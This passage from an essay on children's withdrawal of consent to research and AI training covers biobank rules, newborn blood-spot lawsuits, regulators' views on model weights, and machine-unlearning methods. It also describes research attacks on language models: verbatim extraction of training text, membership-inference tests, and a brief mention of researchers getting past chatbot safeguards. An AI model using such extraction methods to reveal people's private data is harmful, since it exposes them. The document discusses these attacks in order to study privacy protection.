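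Asking properly is not very expensive: Boyd and colleagues put the cost of phone reminders at about £9 for each additional reply. *Recontacting Pediatric Research Participants for Consent* gives weight to whether researchers still have a relationship with the participant. By that test, a chatbot company has less excuse for not asking than a hospital does, because it can show Hanna a question the next time she logs in, while the hospital may have only her address from when she was four.

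Some children cannot take over the consent decision at 18, so a rule that transfers every decision to them at that age would not fit their families. In SPARK, an American study of autism that has enrolled more than 100,000 autistic children and their relatives, the parents' consent stays in force if a court places a participant under guardianship at adulthood. Anderson, Iampieri and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Consenting Pediatric Research Participants as Legal Adulthood Approaches*, interviewed 46 parents of autistic teenagers in the study. Of these parents, 15 definitely planned guardianship, 11 definitely did not and 20 were unsure. The researchers also spoke to 13 of the teenagers, most of whom did not know they were in SPARK but were willing to stay once they found out.

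### What a withdrawal takes out

If the letter reaches Hanna and she says no, what happens to her samples and data depends on what the biobank promised, and consent forms are often vague. *Emerging issues in paediatric health research consent forms in Canada* found that only 16 percent of forms included a promise to destroy all unused samples or data after withdrawal, and none explained what would happen if parents disagreed with each other or with a mature child.

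UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from half a million people who joined as adults, offers participants three levels of withdrawal. If a participant chooses "no further contact", the biobank stops contacting her but keeps using her samples and following her health records. With "no further access", it also stops collecting new information about her but keeps using what it has. With "no further use", it destroys her samples and stops giving her data to researchers, but it cannot remove her data from analyses they have already done.

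Pediatric biobanks draw a similar line between future and past use. When Boston Children's Hospital cannot reach a patient at 18, it allows no new research on her samples but does not recall anything it has already shared. Withdrawal applies to stored samples and data, but not to results already produced from them.

Removing names can make withdrawal impossible. At most of the eMERGE hospitals, staff who could not reach a grown donor deleted her identifying information and kept the sample. This protected her privacy, but if she asked for her sample back at twenty-five, nobody could tell which one was hers. A developer that removes names from children's chats before training creates the same problem, so it should let people withdraw first.

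### Blood spots in Texas and Michigan

The largest destruction of children's samples involved blood collected for newborn screening. Soon after a birth in the United States, a nurse pricks the baby's heel and puts a few drops of blood on a paper card, which a state laboratory tests for rare diseases. Texas began keeping the leftover cards in 2002 and let researchers use some of them without asking the parents.

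Andrea Beleno and other parents sued Texas in 2009. In a settlement that December, the state agreed to destroy more than five million blood-spot cards it had stored without consent and to disclose which research projects had used the blood. The Texas Tribune later reported that the state had given about 800 spots to a military laboratory building a forensic DNA database.

The blood cards had been a nearly complete record of a generation of Texan babies, useful for studying birth defects and childhood cancers. Many parents would probably have agreed to their use, but the state had never asked. It had no practical way to find out which of the five million families objected, so it destroyed all the cards. An organisation that doesn't ask for consent at the start may later have to choose between ignoring the people who object and discarding the contributions of those who don't. Even this settlement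 did not undo the studies scientists had already completed with the blood.

Michigan's BioTrust makes leftover blood spots available for research. Parents, or the children from age 18, can ask the state to destroy a card, but this opt-out is of little use to anyone who has never heard of the programme. A group of parents sued in 2018 (*Kanuszewski*). In 2022 the state agreed to destroy about three million spots in a partial settlement, and the next year a federal judge ruled that keeping and using the remaining blood without proper consent was unconstitutional. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2025.

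The Michigan parents won more by settlement than by judgment. The appeal court's decision concerns what the US Constitution forbids a state to do, so it does not determine what a private company owes its customers. But it weakens any argument that American courts already recognise a general right to get a child's sample back.

### Where a trained model fits

UK Biobank periodically notifies researchers who use its data when participants withdraw. In *Making AI Forget You*, a paper on deleting data from machine learning models, Antonio Ginart and colleagues (2019) reproduced a notice that one of them had received by email. It reminded researchers that participants are free to withdraw at any time, and said that some people in their dataset no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on UK Biobank data. Ginart and colleagues cited the notice as a reason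 to look for efficient ways to remove one person's data from a trained model.

A researcher who receives a withdrawal notice can easily update her data file by looking up the withdrawn participants' codes and deleting their rows. Biobanks destroy stored samples but leave finished analyses alone, so if she has already trained a model on those rows, what she should do with it depends on which of the two it more closely resembles.

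Suppose a team used Hanna's marrow, along with samples from two thousand other children, to show that a gene variant makes a relapse more likely. If she withdraws at eighteen, the hospital incinerates her tubes but does not retract the published article. There are good reasons to keep the article. Copies are already in libraries and on other people's computers. Doctors rely on the finding, and other scientists need a stable record to check it against. Readers cannot learn anything about Hanna from a percentage based on two thousand children.

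These reasons apply only partly to a model. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, they can't be recalled any more than a published journal article can. But a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off or replace it, just as a hospital can destroy its stored samples. The need for a stable record might justify keeping an archived copy so that other scientists can check the research, but it doesn't justify selling access to the model for another five years.

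The point about what readers can learn is the hardest to apply to AI models, because an average is one number, while even the small Texas hospital model has more than a million weights. Keeping a model is much more like keeping Hanna's sample if the model can repeat one of her chats word for word, and more like keeping the published percentage if it has only become slightly better at predicting relapses.

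A study's finding and a trained model are also used differently. The relapse study ended when the team published it, and a doctor who applies the finding does not rerun the team's analysis. A company runs its model every time a customer asks a question, and may train the next version from the same weights. In this way a model is like a cell line, a population of cells that a laboratory grows from one person's tissue and keeps using for decades after the original sample is gone. The comparison is imperfect because a cell line carries a single donor's genome, while a model mixes contributions from thousands or millions of people.

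The biobank precedent therefore supports leaving published findings in place after a withdrawal, including the findings of a paper about a model, but it does not show that a company may keep running the model itself. Biobanks leave finished analyses in place partly because they cannot recall them, whereas a company can often replace a model it controls. Whether it should have to do so for one person depends on the cost of replacing the model and on how much of that person's data is still in the weights.

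## What withdrawal asks of a trained model, and whether the weights hold the child's data

Suppose that at eighteen Hanna writes to the camera company and the chatbot company to withdraw consent. Each company can take up to six measures, most of which leave the trained model unchanged.

| Measure | What the developer does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting | Takes in no new data about her | Everything it already holds, and every model trained on it |
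| Delete stored copies | Erases her files from its servers and training sets | Trained models, and copies that other companies hold |
| Leave the data out of future training | Keeps her files out of new training runs | Existing models, and whatever later models inherit from their weights |
| Suppress outputs | Adds filters or refusals that hide information about her | The weights |
| Approximately remove the influence | Adjusts the weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen her data | Possibly traces of the data, and earlier copies of the model |
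| Retrain or delete the model | Builds a new model without her data, or shuts the old one down | Copies that other people downloaded, and later models built from the old one |

Stopping collection, deleting files and keeping them out of future training all concern data that a company can find in a database. But approximate unlearning methods usually need the examples whose influence they are meant to remove, so a company that deletes Hanna's clips before cleaning up the model may lose the means to do so. A company that scrapes the web also needs a record of what it deleted, or its scraper will collect the same birthday photo again.

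The chatbot company can leave Hanna's chats out of future training and still start its next model from the current weights. It can then truthfully tell her that the new training run excluded her chats, although the new model inherits whatever the old one learned from them.

Developers tend to prefer output suppression. In the British regulator's 2024 consultation on generative AI, industry respondents argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or impossible, and that developers should handle erasure requests with filters on the finished product, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Civil society groups replied that a developer who cannot uphold people's rights is acting unlawfully and must retrain. Filters are quick to install and may be all that Hanna needs if her worry is that a stranger will ask the chatbot about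 her. But they work only where the company controls access, since anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Researchers have also got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots to extract training text. A filter that blocks Hanna's address also has to contain it in some form, so the company must keep a record of the people who requested erasure.

Hanna's GDPR rights over the files extend to the model only if its weights contain her personal data, which is partly a question of fact.

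### How text ends up in the weights

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its weights determine a probability for every possible next token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as training that has made one continuation far more likely than any other, and compares it to a loaded die that lands on three 95 percent of the time.

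Their example is the first Harry Potter novel. They gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had the program pick the most probable token at every step. This produced an effectively verbatim copy of the whole novel, with the same result on every run. Researchers cannot locate the novel in the weights, but they infer that it is there because the model reproduces it.

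That inference is safe for a long passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies it to commercial models whose training data outsiders don't know, on the ground that a model would almost never produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. The inference is much less safe for a single sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a model reproduced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, apparently from memory. The same method also made Llama 2 13B reproduce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model could not have memorised Brunson's remark, so the test with Gretzky's line does not show that the line was memorised.

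A fair test therefore needs a comparison with text the model has never seen. If a chatbot correctly completes "Hanna's rabbit is called" with "Biscuit", testers should also check how often it gives that name for a girl who doesn't exist, because Biscuit is a common name for a rabbit and the model could produce it without having memorized Hanna's data.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. Their idea is that a model has memorised a text to the extent that it helps to compress that text beyond what general knowledge of the language allows. In simplified notation, the amount memorised is

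mem(x) = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

where x is the text, M the trained model, R a reference model that stands for general knowledge, and H the number of bits needed to write x down with the help of the models named after the bar. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs. Say Hanna once typed that her rabbit ate her Latin homework, and the sentence takes 60 bits with the reference model alone. If it takes 45 bits with the chatbot's help, the chatbot has memorised 15 bits of it. If it takes almost none, the chatbot has memorised the sentence.

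To find the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the researchers added strings, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight.

They mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity is

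8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

If the model's capacity were divided evenly across its training text, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would have about 2 bits of it. Ordinary text might need 3 bits per token even with a good reference model, so storing the conversation word for word would take about 3,000 bits. The model therefore cannot hold most of its training text verbatim.

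The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2. A lower figure strengthens the conclusion about the average text, since at 0.8 bits the share falls to about 0.0004 bits per token.

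The same arithmetic gives the Texas hospital model about 6.6 million bits for 1.6 million patients, or roughly four bits per patient. That is enough to pick one item from a list of sixteen, but far too little to store a medical history.

However, an average is weak evidence about any one child. Three thousand bits is about a ten-millionth of the larger model's capacity, so the model has plenty of room for Hanna's conversation. Whether the model stores it depends on which texts take up the space.

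### Is a child's data the kind that models memorise?

Whether a model memorises a text depends most on how often the text is repeated in the training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), studies have consistently found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears more often. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their training data. Once the training set was large enough, their models completed sentences from it no more often than sentences they had never seen, so the correct completions came from general knowledge of the language.

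Unusual text is also at risk of being memorised. Learning a language in general helps a model predict ordinary sentences, but it helps little with a string of facts that resembles nothing else. Early extraction attacks recovered rare and sensitive material. Among related languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text, so a teenager who chats in Faroese may be more exposed than one who chats in Danish.

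Most of what a fourteen-year-old types into a chatbot is typed only once and isn't unusual. Thousands of others ask for help with the same essay on the same novel. But over several months, Hanna also repeatedly mentions her name, her school, her brother's nickname and a friend's eating disorder. These repeated details are unlike anyone else's, and they are also the ones that identify her.

Camera footage has a similar problem. A camera fixed above a cot films the same face, blanket and wallpaper for hundreds of nights. Software that removes exact duplicates would keep all these clips, because each differs slightly from the last. A hospital record stands out if it lists a metabolic disorder that five children in the state have, but not if it lists only ear infections or asthma. A photo that a parent posts once on a family blog is probably fairly safe from memorisation, unless other sites copy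 it.

None of these measurements used children's chats or clips, so this is an inference from how memorisation works in general. A typical child's data is probably too ordinary for a large model to store word for word, but the exceptions are likely to be the parts a person would most want to withdraw. A developer could reduce the risk by removing near-duplicates and names before training. After training, the developer would have to test for memorised details child by child.

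### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Sometimes an outsider who cannot extract a text from a model can still tell that the model was trained on it, which is called membership inference. This can be harmful in itself if being in the dataset reveals something private. If a model was trained only on the records of patients in a psychiatric ward for teenagers, anyone who shows that Hanna's record was in the training data has shown that she was a patient there.

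A model usually makes smaller errors on text it was trained on, so the simplest test is to pick an error cutoff and guess that any text below it was in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that this test works well on large models trained on small datasets and gets worse as the dataset grows. Their formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing once there are about a hundred training tokens per parameter. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

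That result concerns the average record and a simple test. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger test. For each target model, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of the same pool of text, so about half of the reference models were trained on any given document. They then checked whether the target model's error on the document was more like the errors of the reference models trained on it or of those that were not. In all, they trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

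The test's score was the probability that it ranked a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model size (parameters) | Passes through the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1 | 0.699 |
| 1,018 million | 1 | 0.553 |
| 44 million | 1, on the full dataset | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 2, on half the dataset | 0.744 |
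| 140 million | 10 | 0.797 |

After a single pass, which is common in large training runs, the score stayed below 0.7 for every model trained on the usual amount of data for its size. More passes raised the score. Longer documents and documents from late in training were also easier to detect.

These findings suggest that children's data is more exposed when it is used for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning comes last, uses a smaller dataset and often goes through it several times. Training for the Texas model also made five passes through its patients' histories. However, Hayes and colleagues studied models trained on web text, so their scores may not carry over to lists of diagnosis codes.

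A test can detect that a text was in the training data even when nobody can extract the text from the model. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. They then tried to extract the text of those 713. Even for the most exposed one, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of success. Morris and colleagues likewise found cases in which their simple test identified training texts almost perfectly but extraction failed every time. A company that reports only that nobody could extract Hanna's chats has therefore not shown that the model contains no detectable trace of them.

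Hanna can hardly run the strong test herself, because she would have to supply the chat and pay someone to train 128 models like the company's. The company already knows from its list that her chats were in the training data, but it could run such tests on a smaller scale to estimate how exposed she is, and tell her the result.

### What regulators say about the weights

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority took the position most convenient for developers, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the mathematical relations between them, so in the authority's view the weights contain no information about any particular person. People could still exercise their rights over inputs and outputs, but they could not demand erasure from the model itself. On this view, a company that deletes Hanna's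 files and filters the model's outputs has met the erasure requirement.

The Harry Potter result undermines the argument about tokens, because the novel also went into Llama as fragments and still came out whole. The Hamburg authority may often be right about an ordinary chat that appeared in the training data once, but the reason depends on the chat and the model, so its conclusion doesn't hold for language models in general.

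In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the European Data Protection Board said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about a person directly from it, or obtain that data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The developer needs documents to support its claim that the model is anonymous. A model designed to reproduce someone, for example by imitating her voice, can't be anonymous.

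If the chatbot company can show that its model is anonymous, Hanna's rights cover only the files. Otherwise, the GDPR continues to apply to the weights, and she can argue that her right to erasure does too. The Opinion also covers models that developers built unlawfully and, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out, the position of other companies that later use such a model. That would matter if Hanna's parents had no authority to consent.

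This approach fits the measurements better than Hamburg's, because memorisation varies between models and between texts, but it is much harder to apply. A regulator has to reach a conclusion about the model as a whole, even though the model might be anonymous for a million children and not for the one with the rare disorder. What counts as "reasonably likely" also depends on the state of the art. Before Hayes and colleagues ran their strong test, weaker tests had often done no better than guessing on large language models, so a developer could have cited them as proof that outsiders could detect nothing.

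According to a summary on JD Supra, earlier ICO guidance in the UK required developers to delete a model in response to an erasure request only if the model contained training data. The ICO thus accepted that some models do. On 8 October 2026 it published a report on ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. All ten had changed their data protection practices or promised to, according to DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026). The changes included clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. DIGIT says the report takes a position on whether models may contain personal data, but doesn't say what that position is. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists models and personal data as one of five topics on which the ICO set expectations for developers.

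The ICO also conceded that the way developers now train these models makes it technically hard to comply with British data protection law, in a statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. It said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. This admission is striking because regulators usually tell a company that cannot comply with a law to stop. It suggests that the ICO does not expect to order general retraining soon, and that Parliament might change the duties to fit the technology.

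California's privacy act, as amended in 2024, recognises that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it, as Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* explains. The test is whether the system can output the information, so nobody has to work out how the weights store it. But the wording leaves a loophole, because a company could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the information, even though the weights haven't changed.

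### What copyright courts say about the weights

Two courts reached opposite decisions on a similar question in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not "store or reproduce" them. A week later, in a case the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", in a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). CMS, another law firm, reports that the Munich judges thought it was enough that the model could produce the lyrics recognisably, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

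Neither ruling settles the matter. OpenAI decided to appeal and indicated that memorisation would be a main issue (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

Part of the disagreement may be about facts. Popular lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, so they are the kind of text a model would memorise, while most stock photographs appear far less often. The courts also seem to differ on principle, since the Munich judges looked at the model's output and the London judge looked at what the weights are. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in such cases, and Cooper expect courts to adopt a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under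 current American law.

Whether the weights are a copy matters a great deal to developers. If they are, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody ever prompts it for the lyrics.

The Munich reasoning helps Hanna because it undermines the argument that mere probabilities cannot contain anything. But copyright protects the wording of a text, while data protection covers any information about a person. If the chatbot can tell a stranger that Hanna was treated for leukaemia, it reveals her medical history even if it contains no copy of anything she wrote. A court could therefore agree with the London judge about photographs and still hold that a model contains personal data.

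### When nothing about her can be recovered

Suppose the chatbot company passes its tests. Nobody can extract anything Hanna wrote, the strong membership test does no better than guessing on her chats, and the model's outputs contain no information about her. The company has deleted her files and will leave them out of future training. But training on her chats changed the weights slightly, and the company still earns money from those weights. Has it honoured her withdrawal?

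On a harm-based view it has. On this view, withdrawal is meant to protect Hanna from what other people could learn about her or do to her with her data. Suppose the company had trained a second model without her chats, and no test could tell the two models apart. Hanna could not name anything she would gain from a switch to the second model. Retraining would take a great deal of money and electricity, only to produce a model that affects her in the same way.

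On a control-based view, the company has not honoured the withdrawal, because Hanna objected to taking part, not to being found out. If a neighbour borrowed her bicycle every night and returned it clean before she woke, she would lose nothing, but most people would still say that he needed her permission. She may also have reasons unrelated to privacy, for example if she is a pacifist and the company has begun to sell the model to armies. Paul Ramsey's point that a child can be wronged without being harmed applies here, and the test with the mixed-up labels does not refute it.

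Unlike the bicycle, the model never belonged to Hanna. The company could compare her to a bricklayer who leaves a building site, who can refuse to lay another brick but cannot have his wall taken down. Hanna could reply that the bricklayer chose the job and was paid for it, while someone else signed her up when she was a child. This reply is only as strong as the case against her parents' permission, so it is stronger against the camera company than against a hospital that trained on records without names. If her parents had no authority to give permission, Hanna doesn't need the control-based view of withdrawal, because she can object that the training was never permitted.

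The harm-based view also has a weakness, because it judges people one at a time. The company could truthfully tell each of a million teenagers that her chats made no detectable difference, yet the model might be noticeably worse without any of them. The boy whose head-camera footage trained a word-learning model is the extreme case, because that model would not exist without him. A fair test would compare the current model with one trained without everybody who has withdrawn. If the difference is noticeable, the company is still benefiting from the data of people who have withdrawn.

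When a child is one person among millions in the training data and her parents gave valid permission, the harm-based view seems the better guide to what a company must do immediately. Retraining a large model for a change that nobody can detect would be hard to justify. Hanna's wish not to take part still matters, and the company can respect it more cheaply by leaving her data out the next time it trains a model from scratch. The company should also have to prove that none of her data can be recovered, using the strongest tests available, and test again when better methods appear, because weak tests can miss data that is still recoverable.

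Likewise, under the European Data Protection Board's test, the GDPR no longer applies to running a model once it is anonymous, regardless of what the people in the training data would have preferred.

### Genomic data and relatives

With genomic data, the two views can disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the hospital sequenced Hanna's DNA when she had leukaemia and used it, along with her brother Emil's, to train a model that predicts relapses. At eighteen she withdraws, and the hospital destroys her samples and data and retrains the model without them. On the control-based view, it has done everything she could ask.

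But Hanna and Emil share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If a rare variant runs in their family, the model can still learn it from Emil's data. According to Stanford Law School's article, a model can use the relevant patterns to infer traits about someone or her family without having her stored DNA sequence. Anyone who obtains a new sample from Hanna could run it through the retrained model and get much the same prediction as before. If she was worried about what an insurer might find out, the withdrawal has barely helped her.

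The hospital could do more only by removing Emil's data too, and he may want it to stay. The article raises the question of whose right should prevail when one sibling consents and the other demands deletion, and suggests that lawmakers may need to consider privacy at the level of the family. It is hard to see how a family right would work without giving someone a veto. If Hanna could withdraw Emil's genome, she would be deciding for him much as their parents once decided for her, and if he could keep hers in the model, her own right to withdraw it would have no effect. Letting each of them decide about their own record is imperfect, but it is the only rule under which nobody donates or withdraws another adult's DNA.

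Parents who agree to have a child's genome sequenced are also deciding for other family members. The child inherited half of that genome from each parent and will pass some of it on to any future grandchildren. Removing names does little to protect any of them, because a genome can identify a person by itself. The consent form should explain this, since withdrawing consent later cannot undo the disclosure.

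Limits on how people may use predictions would protect Hanna better here than any change to the weights. For example, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act restricts what employers and health insurers may do with genetic information. Such a rule protects her whether a prediction comes from her own record, her brother's, or that of a stranger with the same variant.

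## Exact removal by retraining, sharding and separable models

Suppose tests show that the chatbot can still reproduce some of Hanna's chats, and the company agrees to remove them from the weights. To judge whether the removal has worked, researchers compare the altered model with the one the company would have had if it had never trained on her chats.

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training algorithm, so that A(D) is the trained model. D \ F means the data without the forget set, and U is the procedure that removes F. The removal is exact if

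P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) = P(A(D \ F) ∈ T) for every set T of possible models

In words, the removal procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without Hanna's chats.

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. It starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that training on different data can also lead to the same weights, so nobody can confirm a removal from the weights alone. Hanna would have to trust the company's account of what it did, or an auditor who had checked the code.

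### Retraining from scratch

Retraining meets the definition automatically, because the company deletes Hanna's chats and runs the same training algorithm on the rest, as the right-hand side of the equation describes. Retraining has to start from fresh random weights, because her chats influenced the old ones. It also needs everyone else's data, so a company that has deleted its old recordings to comply with a retention limit can't rebuild the same model without Hanna.

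In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 of Nvidia's H100 processors for three days. That is about 37,000 processor-hours, which would cost $74,000 if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 17 times as much, or seven weeks on the same 512 processors.

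The leading chatbots run on much larger models, whose developers don't usually publish training costs. Oualha (2025) writes in *SoK* that training a large language model may take months. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. That seems too sweeping for the smaller of these models. Spending $74,000 to remove one teenager's chats would be absurd, but a company could spend it once a year to remove the data of everyone who had withdrawn since the last retraining.

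For small models, cost is hardly an excuse for not retraining. The Texas hospital's model has about 1/3,800 as many weights as the one Shi and colleagues trained, so the hospital could probably retrain it every year without the data of former patients who had withdrawn. The camera company may be able to do the same if its sleep detector is a small model.

If Europe's right to erasure covers model weights, a company that waits for its annual retraining to remove data will usually miss the one-month deadline. It will also have to rebuild every later model it developed from the old weights.

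In theory, exact removal does not always require retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) proves this for one idealised family of training algorithms, which choose a model at random, with better-fitting models more likely. For these algorithms, a developer can reach exactly the right distribution of models using only the original algorithm and the forget set. The proof does not supply a method for an ordinary chatbot.

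### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make exact removal cheaper, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to set it up before training begins:

1. It divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so an example can influence only the model for its own shard.
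3. It feeds each model its shard in slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first and second together, and so on. The developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When a user asks for a prediction, all the models answer and the most common answer wins.

If Hanna's clips are in the fourth slice of the seventh shard, the developer deletes them, goes back to the copy of the seventh model it saved before training on that slice, and continues training from there. The other models never trained on her clips, so they stay as they are. The removal is exact because the developer ends up with the models that the same procedure would have produced without her clips.

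Most of the saving comes from sharding. For a single withdrawal, using 20 shards cuts the retraining to about a twentieth. Slicing speeds up that retraining by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, because the developer almost always has to repeat the last training steps, which use nearly the whole shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard. They compared it with retraining a single model on all the remaining data.

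| Training data | Examples withdrawn | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (250,000) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photos of house numbers (about 605,000) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet, photos of 1,000 kinds of object (about 1.28 million) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet result is poor on both counts. The accuracy figure is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses. With 1,000 categories and 20 shards, each model learns a category from only about 64 photos, and a vote among 20 poorly trained models doesn't fully make up for that. A children's hospital would have the same problem with rare diseases. If five patients have a metabolic disorder and their records fall into five different shards, no model is trained on more than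 one case.

Pretraining reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues took a model already trained on ImageNet and used shards only to adapt it to a smaller set of photos. With 10 shards, the system's first guess was right about 4 percentage points less often than without sharding. But this helps only if nobody will want to withdraw pretraining data. A company that pretrains on scraped family photos and shards only its customers' clips can remove the clips exactly, but not the photos.

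Sharding is harder to apply to chatbots. A developer with 20 shards would have to store 20 language models and run all of them for every answer. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) adapted SISA to language tasks so that the developer has fewer weights to retrain. But Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez note in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2026) that exact methods can require more resources than full retraining. A company also can't shard a model it has already trained on all the data together.

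### Thirty withdrawals and twenty shards

How much sharding saves depends on where the withdrawals fall. Suppose the camera company trains its sleep detector in 20 equal shards, and 30 young adults withdraw in the same year. If the company assigned children to shards at random, each withdrawal misses a particular shard with probability 0.95. The chance that all 30 miss it is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 0.215. The expected number of shards that lose at least one child is

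20 × (1 − 0.95^30) ≈ 15.7

The company would have to retrain nearly 16 of its 20 models, so sharding would save only about a fifth of the work. Handling each request as it arrived would take one and a half times the work of retraining on everything once, because it would require thirty separate retrainings, each on a twentieth of the data.

Now suppose the company puts all children born in the same year into one shard. If the 30 people who withdraw have all just turned 18, they share a birth year, so the company retrains one model instead of 16.

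Most companies can't predict who will ask for deletion, but a company that holds children's data can know years ahead when each person will become an adult and can first decide alone. In 2044, it could write to everyone born in 2026, wait for the answers and retrain that year's shard once. If it treated silence as a refusal, it might have to remove most of the shard, since only 24 percent of the young people in the Bristol study agreed at 18 to the use of their health records. It could then retrain on the data of those who had agreed, or switch that year's model off.

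Grouping by birth year works less well if people withdraw at other ages. Someone may learn about the clips only at 25, and if 30 people from ten birth years withdrew, they would affect ten shards. The company must also keep all of a child's clips in one shard. If it spread several hundred clips of Hanna randomly across the shards, her withdrawal alone would almost certainly affect all 20 models. A clip that shows her with her brother Emil belongs to two birth years, so a withdrawal by either of them could force the company to retrain the model that used it.

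Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea for an imagined company with users in three countries, where people in one country were up to ten times as likely to withdraw as those in another. Putting the examples most likely to be withdrawn into fewer, smaller shards reduced the average amount of retraining. Accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for random shards.

The loss would probably be larger if real children were grouped by birth year. The countries were hypothetical, so the examples presumably differed little between them, whereas children born in different years differ a great deal at any given time. If a hospital trains a model in 2026 and groups patients by birth year, the model for 2025 learns only from data about babies, and the model for 2010 learns mostly from data about older children. When a teenager comes in with chest pain, several of the models that vote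 were trained on no data from teenagers. With random shards, every model learns from patients of all ages.

Grouping can also be unfair. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people for whom a model works poorly may be more likely to withdraw, and that grouping them together could make its predictions for them even worse. A developer that sorted children by their likelihood of objecting might concentrate one minority in a few small shards. Grouping by birth year is less troubling because everyone reaches 18, but a company should still check accuracy separately for each age group.

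### Certified removal and differential privacy

Exact removal requires two probabilities to be equal. Certified removal allows a small difference, provided the developer can prove a limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it by the condition

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

Here x is the record to remove, M is the removal procedure, and T is any set of possible models. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities can differ. If ε is 0, they are equal and the removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and if ε is 1, by a factor of at most 2.72.

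Guo and colleagues' procedure estimates how far the record moved the weights and moves them back. This leaves a small error, which could still reveal something about the record, so the developer adds random noise during the original training to hide it. The errors build up as more people withdraw. Once they exceed what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain.

In one test, the researchers sorted a million photographs by the kind of scene they showed. Preparing the model for removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. In return, the developer could remove more than 10,000 photos before it had to retrain, and each removal took about half a second instead of two minutes.

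The proof covers only linear models, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs. In the photo test, a much larger network turned each picture into a list of numbers, which a linear model then took as input. The procedure could remove data only from the linear model, not from the network, which was trained on other, public pictures.

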